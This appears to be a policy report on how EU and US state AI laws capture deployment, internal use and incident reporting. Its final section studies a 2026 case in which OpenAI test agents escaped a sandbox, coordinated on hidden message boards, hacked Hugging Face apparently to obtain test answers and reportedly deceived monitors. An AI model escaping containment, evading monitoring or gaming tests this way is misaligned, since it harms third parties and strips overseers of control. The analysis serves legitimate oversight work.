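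The Act's definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), as Standard Intelligence paraphrases it, doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, and the code's glossary provides that the Act's definitions prevail over the code's. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach that injured no one and did little property damage was not a serious incident, and that the code's five-day deadline for reporting it never applied. The argument seems weak for a signatory, because the code expressly names these breaches and provides that it should be interpreted to serve its purpose of managing systemic risk. It is stronger for a company that hasn't signed, since only the Act's definition binds it.

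Developers must include data on near misses in a serious incident report only if they can reasonably assume a connection to the incident. Otherwise, they report a near miss to the AI Office through an updated Model Report, and only if they decide that it undermines the case for accepting the model's risks.

### Signatories and everyone else

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety and security chapter and that Meta has declined. The news site Arab 48 also names Microsoft and Mistral among the code's signatories (*قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

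A company that refuses to sign the code still has every duty under the Act. Under Article 55(2), a company that doesn't follow an approved code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which such a company is expected to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's. Under the same guidelines, it may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, including questions about modifications throughout a model's life. The AI Office could therefore end up knowing as much about Meta's models as about OpenAI's, but it would have to request the information. Signing isn't a complete defence either, because the code is, by its own terms, a guide, and adopting it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

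### User numbers as a trigger

Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII. Recital 111 gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business users and end-users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. These are the first triggers in this report that depend on what happens to a model after training.

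Compute remains the main trigger because a provider must notify the Commission when its model crosses 10^25 FLOP, but Article 52(1) creates no such duty when a model reaches 100 million users. The Commission has to notice that model itself or receive an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The developer of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and used by 200 million people therefore owes no notification under Article 52 until the Commission acts, whereas the developer of the 400-billion-parameter example model must notify even if nobody uses it.

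It is also unclear whether popularity alone could justify a designation. Recital 111 suggests it could, because it treats high-impact capabilities and significant market impact through reach as alternatives. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. A mediocre chatbot with an enormous audience might influence an election or spread a bias widely without having such capabilities.

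*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) argues that some risks, such as those from bias, become systemic when many people use a model, whether or not it is at the technological frontier. The study was written for the Commission's research service and does not represent the Commission's position. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model and proposes a way to measure it. A developer may not know this number, because if it sells access to a company whose own app has 50 million users, its records could show one customer.

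It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model on these grounds. Article 52(6) requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a designation should eventually become public. For now, it is safer to treat user numbers as a basis on which the Commission can designate models than as one it uses in practice.

The European Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold, which it has the power to change. One alternative would define the threshold relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. This would keep the AI Office's workload stable but would still select models by training compute. Recital 111 also permits future thresholds to take account of how many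 users a model may affect.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied to providers for a year before the Commission could enforce them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That year ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The scientific panel has 60 members, and the Commission has opened tools for complaints and whistleblowing, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.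 The whistleblower tool gives the AI Office information that doesn't depend on what a developer chooses to report.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The requests came a few weeks after several widely reported security incidents at large AI laboratories, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

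Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Arab 48 may have merged the two sets, since Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests. The Commission had not named the recipients, and a request does not in itself mean a company broke the law.

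The questions about monitoring are the most relevant to how models are used. Article 91 lets the Commission demand any additional information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and Article 55 covers risks from use. The AI Office can therefore probably ask for user numbers, tool permissions or records of misuse when it investigates whether a developer assessed its risks properly. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It has already used its power to ask about deployed models, which the American agency never clearly did. But the regulator sends an information request when it has a question, and the answers may be out of date a few months later.

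It is less certain whether companies had to answer the first requests. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer a simple request under the Act's parallel rules for AI systems, but they can be fined for a misleading answer.

### Models that never reach the market

A developer can train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and use it only inside the company, for example to write the code for its successor. Lawyers and the Commission disagree on whether the Act's duties apply in that case.

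IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy specialists, reads the Act narrowly, as regulating only models on the EU market. It relies on Article 3(63), whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market, and on Article 2(8), which removes the same activities from the Act's scope. On this reading, the Act probably doesn't cover an unreleased model used to write code for its successor, since that work looks very much like development.

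The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) relies on recital 97, which exempts a purely internal model only if it poses no systemic risk. Its *General FAQ* also applies the duties to internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A model that screens a company's job applicants could meet the second condition even if it is never sold.

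Two articles partly support the Commission's reading. Article 52 requires a provider to notify as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which is often before the model exists, and Article 55 mentions risks from development separately from risks from marketing. Defenders of the narrow reading can answer that both provisions make sense for a model intended for the market, and so prove nothing about one that will never be sold. Recital 97 supports the Commission more directly, but in EU law a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it.

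The narrow reading fits the wording of the definition better, at least for models that a company uses for research. It fits less well when a model runs a company's servers or handles its customer support, because these are ordinary operations. The Commission's view matters in practice because the Commission enforces the rules, but a company with a valuable unreleased model would have a serious argument to take to court.

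Even if the Commission is right, the code never requires a Model Report for a model that stays inside the company, because the report is due by the time a signatory places the model on the market. The notification and incident reports would still be required, but they contain no routine account of internal use. If the company later releases the model, Measure 7.1 covers the earlier period retrospectively. A developer that used a model internally from January and released it in July would not have to describe that use until July, after six months in which the model might have helped to build its replacement.

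### Checking the eight facts

The Act alone requires a provider to send the AI Office only two things without being asked, its notification and its reports of serious incidents. These partly cover incidents but none of the other seven facts. The table shows what the code adds for its signatories, excluding anything the AI Office would have to request.

| Fact about use | Covered for signatories? | What the developer must send |
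|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Partly | The versions on the market or in use, but no breakdown of customers |
| Volume of use | No | A description of use, but no count of users, requests or tokens |
| Tools and permissions | Partly | An outline of the model's affordances, and material changes to them, but not what each customer has connected |
| Autonomy | Partly | An outline of capabilities and affordances, but not how long models run unsupervised or how many copies work at once |
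| Safeguards in force | Yes | All safety measures, their limits, and differences between versions |
| Internal use | Partly | Past and expected use, including in building other models, at a level of detail the developer chooses and only for models it releases |
| Changes after release | Mostly | New training, tools or inference compute, if they undermine the case for accepting the risks |
| Incidents and near misses | Mostly | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, but near misses only in some cases |

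## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI companies to report regularly to the state on the risks of using their models internally. Neither the revoked American order nor the EU's AI Act clearly required this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

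SB 53 follows an approach that Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify" in their report for Newsom. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The law was a compromise that followed Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

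### Who the law covers

The enacted text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The count of computing power includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to an earlier model, so successive training runs on the same model add up. The Commerce Department's proposal had left this unclear. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model probably isn't a frontier developer, because that definition depends on the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

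Because of the revenue test, a start-up with no revenue could train a frontier model without having to report regularly to California on how it uses the model internally. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 56 million hours of H100 chip time at half the chip's peak speed. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that costs about $112 million, which the start-up could raise from investors. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish a short report when it released the model. If it never released the model, the state might not learn anything about it until something went badly wrong.

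SB 53 never requires developers to report how much compute they used. When a company publishes the safety framework that the law requires of large frontier developers, readers can infer that it has crossed 10^26 operations, but not whether its largest model took 1.1 × 10^26 or ten times that. Developers also don't have to notify the state when they cross the threshold, so officials would have to work out for themselves that a company had failed to publish a framework. The law uses compute only to trigger its requirements, and its omissions about deployment come from separate choices about what reports must contain.

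The threshold may change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider how soon developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues used much the same criteria to compare thresholds. The listed considerations do not include how many people use a model.

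### Four flows of information

| Document | Who must provide it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | By the time of release | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The Office of Emergency Services, confidentially |
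| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services, confidentially |

The framework must describe how a company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and its response to incidents. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers only have to say "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. However, a company can be fined for breaking its own published framework, so its promises have some legal force. This also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is hard to break.

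The transparency report comes closest to describing deployment. Every frontier developer must publish its website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under their frameworks.

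A report published on release day can only cover intended uses. If a developer lists coding and research and later finds that half its customers want medical advice, it does not have to publish a new report. It must do so only when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial, so one company might publish a new report after giving a model a web browser and another might not.

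The definition of deployment covers making a model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer would therefore need a transparency report for a restricted release to a dozen banks, but not for a year of use by its own engineers.

Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction where they can do so safely, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand that text, although the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

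### The summary of internal-use risks

Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". This requirement fills the gap that the EU code leaves before a model's release. Over six months of purely internal use, a large developer would normally send OES two summaries.

But the law requires a summary of risk assessments, which may include very little about the use itself. A developer could conclude that the risk of its coding agents evading control is low and explain its reasoning, without stating how many agents it runs, what systems they can enter or how much of the next model they are building. A good risk assessment would probably discuss these facts, but the statute doesn't require the summary to include them.

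The word "any" also leaves some doubt about what a company must submit if it has made no assessment. The company's framework partly resolves this, because it must describe how the company assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A company that commits to regular assessments in its framework has to carry them out, but one that commits to assessments only before "extensive" internal use, a term the Act uses but doesn't define, might have nothing to summarise for some time. Companies can also replace the three-month cycle with another "reasonable schedule" by informing the OES in writing, and the law doesn't require the OES's approval.

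The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The Act expressly lets the OES or the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The OES must publish an annual report on incidents but not on internal use. Lawmakers could therefore debate limits on internal use without seeing the most relevant documents, which only a few officials in an emergency agency can access.

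### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

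A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Loss of share value doesn't count as property loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

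The first and third limbs require someone to be hurt or killed. Property damage alone can satisfy the second if it exceeds $1 billion. Only the fourth, which covers deception, requires no harm. CalMatters describes the reporting duty as "including only" deaths, injuries and materialised catastrophic risks. This overlooks the deception limb but gives a fair idea of how high the reporting threshold is.

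Much of the harm that customers could do with a model does not meet that threshold. If a customer follows a model's instructions to make a toxin and injures 40 people, the developer owes no report on a plain reading, because nobody has tampered with the weights, the developer hasn't lost control of the model, and there are too few victims for a catastrophic risk. If a criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that costs payment companies $2 billion, the damage is large enough, but the attack falls outside the cyberattack category because it had meaningful human supervision. Theft of the weights is also not reportable until it leads to an injury or a catastrophe, whereas the EU code lists such a theft as a serious incident with a five-day reporting deadline.

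The deception provision could give the state early warning, but only if several conditions are met. An agent that breaks through a network restriction without hiding anything from its developer may not have used a deceptive technique. If an agent does use one, the developer must still judge whether the behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and two honest safety teams could easily disagree about that.

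SB 53's whistleblower section defines "critical safety incident" slightly more widely, so that property damage from tampering with weights is enough for the first limb. This definition only helps determine which employees are "covered", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, and doesn't widen the companies' reporting duty. SB 53 protects covered employees from retaliation if they take evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the Attorney General or a federal authority, which gives the state one source of information that a company's management doesn't control.

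### Deadlines and penalties

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the OES. The statute doesn't define discovery, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* warns company lawyers. The 15 days might start when an engineer notices strange behaviour in a log, or only when an internal review concludes that it meets the definition. Under the second reading, if the review takes six weeks, the report would be due about eight weeks after the engineer's observation.

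If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. This rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. A developer that learns that thieves plan to use its stolen weights in an attack has no 24-hour duty under the first part of that definition, because nobody has yet been hurt. Most companies would surely call the police even if SB 53 didn't require it.

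The reporting form has to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The developer can amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. Signatories of the EU code must send regular updates and a final analysis of the root cause. SB 53 also gives the OES no express power to ask a developer follow-up questions. That power was the most useful feature of the Commerce Department's proposal.

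The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, compared with up to 3 per cent under the EU AI Act. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a start-up with no revenue and a model trained with 10^26 operations would have to report incidents but would face no fine under that section for failing to do so.

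### What New York and Illinois add

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the three state laws as part of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Unlike SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers to register by 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and directs their information to a dedicated office.

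Registration gives New York a list of the companies it is supposed to supervise, while California has to compile its own. The 72-hour deadline makes reports due 12 days earlier, but it doesn't cover events outside the legal definition of an incident. The dedicated office may be the most valuable of the three changes. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) faults SB 53 for having no dedicated regulator and dispersing its functions. The OES takes the reports, the Attorney General enforces the law, and the Department of Technology reviews the definitions. Specialists who read every company's reports would be more likely to notice when one risk assessment omits something the others discuss.

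Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used none could comply by saying so. An auditor could find that a company skipped a test or ignored its own safety threshold.

An audit makes reports more reliable but doesn't necessarily make them cover more. If a company's framework doesn't require it to track how many copies of a model its customers run unsupervised, an auditor can confirm that the company followed the framework fully and the state still won't have that number. For audits to provide such information, the law would have to specify questions about use or let auditors report whatever they find.

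Auditors also depend on the companies they audit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised this concern because evaluators sign contracts with the developers whose products they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

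In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that begin to address this. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law requires a yearly audit, as Illinois will.

### The first year in California

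When SB 53 took effect, the OES had no official reporting system, and Mondaq told companies to use the contact details on the OES website in the meantime. The office has since opened a secure portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Companies can use it to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the public can use it to report incidents. The OES must review incident reports from companies but can choose whether to review those from the public.

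The portal's page doesn't show how many reports have arrived, so outsiders can't yet tell whether companies have filed any incident reports. From 1 January 2027, the OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, and the Attorney General must produce one about whistleblower reports.

Newsom decided not to wait for those figures. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems, he ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters. The agencies published their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report is not binding, and the Legislature would have to pass new laws to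 carry out its recommendations.

Its recommendations for California include a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, reports on more kinds of incident, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio. UA.News reports that licensed auditors would give state regulators unredacted findings, and that the state would consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies choose them.

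Another proposal would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This would be the first compute figure that California collects, and it would measure models' activity inside a company. If a developer used 10^24 FLOP a day to run a 400-billion-parameter model on its own research, the model would process about 1.25 trillion tokens a day. The figure wouldn't show how closely people supervised that work, but officials could easily spot a tenfold rise between two reports and ask what had changed.

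### Whether a narrow start is enough

Supporters of SB 53 argue that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call this an evidence dilemma. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the same approach, in which structured transparency comes before further regulation. John Bailey reaches a similar conclusion in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

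The approach has advantages. A company can change its framework within weeks when a new risk appears, whereas changing a statute may take years. Published commitments also let journalists, customers and rival companies compare what developers promise, and a false statement about catastrophic risk can violate the law. The approach is also more politically feasible, since the bill that would have required much more was vetoed.

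Critics object that SB 53 is too weak even for a first step. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. But at least one change broadened it, as the final law halved the catastrophic-risk threshold of more than 100 deaths given in an earlier California State Assembly analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for giving officials no emergency powers to respond when they learn of an imminent catastrophe.

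The evidence argument seems to be a good reason to begin with reporting, but it counts against SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. Lawmakers who want to learn which safeguards fail need reports of small failures, which are much more common than large ones and which people can study before anyone dies. Aviation regulators would learn very little if airlines reported only fatal crashes. Under SB 53, the state could receive no incident reports for years, and nobody could tell from that whether the models were safe or their failures had stayed below the reporting threshold.

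Developers see failed tests and odd model behaviour every day, so a much lower threshold could overwhelm a small office with reports. Ziosi and colleagues include how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make. The state could limit the burden by requiring prompt reports only when a model reaches a system outside its authorised environment or someone steals its weights, and quarterly totals for lesser failures. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a critical first step while urging California to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

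Verification is also weak so far. SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue over false statements and protects some whistleblowers, but it doesn't let the OES inspect a company, test a model or demand the records behind a summary, so for now the state mostly has to trust what it receives. Licensed auditors who had to report to the state would improve verification more than a shorter deadline would.

### Checking the eight facts

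The table covers SB 53 as it stood in November 2026 and includes both public disclosures and confidential reports to the state. New York's faster deadline and Illinois's audits would make some entries timelier and more reliable, but neither alone would add information about use.

| Fact about use | Covered? | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Partly | Release date and general restrictions on use, but not who the customers are |
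| Volume of use | No | Intended uses, but no count of users, requests or tokens |
| Tools and permissions | No | Types of output, but not the tools or systems a model can reach |
| Autonomy | No | Nothing on how long models run unsupervised or how many copies work at once |
| Safeguards in force | Partly | The large developer's general approach and steps taken for each model, but not which users are exempt |
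| Internal use | Partly | Summaries of large developers' catastrophic-risk assessments, but not the scale or nature of the use |
| Changes after release | Partly | A new report for a substantially modified model, under criteria that large developers set themselves |
| Incidents and near misses | Partly | Four kinds of critical safety incident, of which only deception of the developer can count without any harm |

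## The 2026 Hugging Face attack as a test of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets. An agent is a model set up to carry out a multi-step task using software tools, without a person directing each step. The attack came six months after California's SB 53 took effect and almost a year after the EU's duties began, so it shows what both required in a serious real case. The public first heard about it from Hugging Face, which neither law required to report anything.

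### The attack

To measure accurately how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software. The models got through that service to the open internet and then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it might store the answers to the test.

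Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed linked to hacking tests. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own testing.

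OpenAI's first post, quoted by Common Dreams, attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Its fuller account of 26 August identified an internal research model with reduced safeguards as the main model involved. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, published an independent investigation the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

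Agents had also escaped before. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI disclosed at a security conference in early August that a group of agents had exchanged notes on a hidden message board throughout May and June and had eventually reached the internet. Staff noticed and cleaned up the affected system, but two days later the agents escaped again without anyone noticing.

### Who learned what, and how

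| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | The public | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement |
| By 21 July | The European Commission | OpenAI had had an incident | A private briefing by OpenAI |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI's post |
| 5 August | The public | Agents had escaped earlier | OpenAI's conference talk |
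| 26 August | The public | How many agents took part and how they communicated | OpenAI's account and METR's investigation |
| By 7 September | The European Commission | Agents had used a German website as a message board | A formal incident report by OpenAI |
| By 16 November | California's Attorney General | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's statements to state investigators |
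| 16 November | The public | The same figure | The state's lawsuit |

Only the activity on the German website led to a confirmed formal report under an AI law. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) says four security researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems made 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a site for developers, between 11 May and 2 July. The Commission declined to say when it received OpenAI's report, so the report could have come before or after the researchers published their findings. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced agents to more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

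Fifteen state attorneys general had to ask OpenAI for information in a letter dated 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They cited a Reuters report that the company had not noticed the hacking for a week. They wanted every record of the agent involved, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation and served a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* to October. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico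 report. The state may therefore have known more in July than the public record shows.

### Whether the attack met California's definition

SB 53 requires a report only for the four kinds of critical safety incident described earlier. Two of them, tampering with model weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but that alone did not require it to report the attack to the state.

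The catastrophic-risk category expressly covers a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents acting for days with nobody directing them would seem to qualify. But the category also has a $1 billion damage threshold, and Hugging Face's findings suggest nothing close to that. Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* describes the law as covering autonomous cyberattacks without mentioning the threshold. The attack was reportable by that description, but the size of the damage rules it out under the statute.

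That leaves deception, which requires no harm. SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running therefore seems too broad. A hidden message board and an attempt to steal the answers could well count as deceptive techniques that subverted the company's controls. In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

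OpenAI could reply that the agents exploited technical flaws and deceived nobody, or that reaching five datasets does not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The second point is harder to argue because OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" and a "warning shot". On balance, there was a respectable case that the attack was reportable, and a cautious company would have filed. Public discussion has largely missed this argument. KQED mentions only death, injury and catastrophic harm, and *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also omits deception from the list of critical safety incidents.

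If the deception category applied, the 15-day period began no later than 21 July, so the report was due by 5 August. OpenAI's public post of 21 July already contained more information than the state's short form requires.

No public record shows whether OpenAI filed a report with California's Office of Emergency Services (OES). According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which. Incident reports to the OES are confidential, so whether OpenAI filed one may remain unknown.

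State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong. But on 4 September he and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, because they expected the technology to move faster than governments, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would not by itself require anyone to report such conduct. But its description fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly and doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so the Legislature could use the same words to widen the law's definition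 of a reportable incident.

### Whether the EU duties applied

The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, and the attack was a borderline case. Nobody died, nobody reported disruption of critical infrastructure, and OpenAI could argue that the harm to Hugging Face's property was not serious. However, OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from 21 July, the deadline passed on 26 July.

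The other difficulty is that most of the activity came from a model OpenAI had not released, and lawyers and the Commission disagree about whether the Act covers such models. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two tested models as unreleased. If Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI couldn't rely entirely on the research exclusion, but it could argue that a test version with weaker refusals was still research.

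Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act could miss an attack carried out only by a more capable, unreleased model, because that model would not yet be for sale.

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies were to send more information, and the Commission would then decide whether to "follow up more formally". This sounds like a briefing rather than a formal incident report, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI later filed one about Hugging Face.

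OpenAI's handling of other incidents doesn't suggest a consistent standard. It filed a formal report about the messages on the German wiki, though Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required one. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no report about a separate incident involving RubyGems, a code repository. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Until the threshold is clear, a company can report a minor incident and leave a worse one unreported without clearly breaking the rules.

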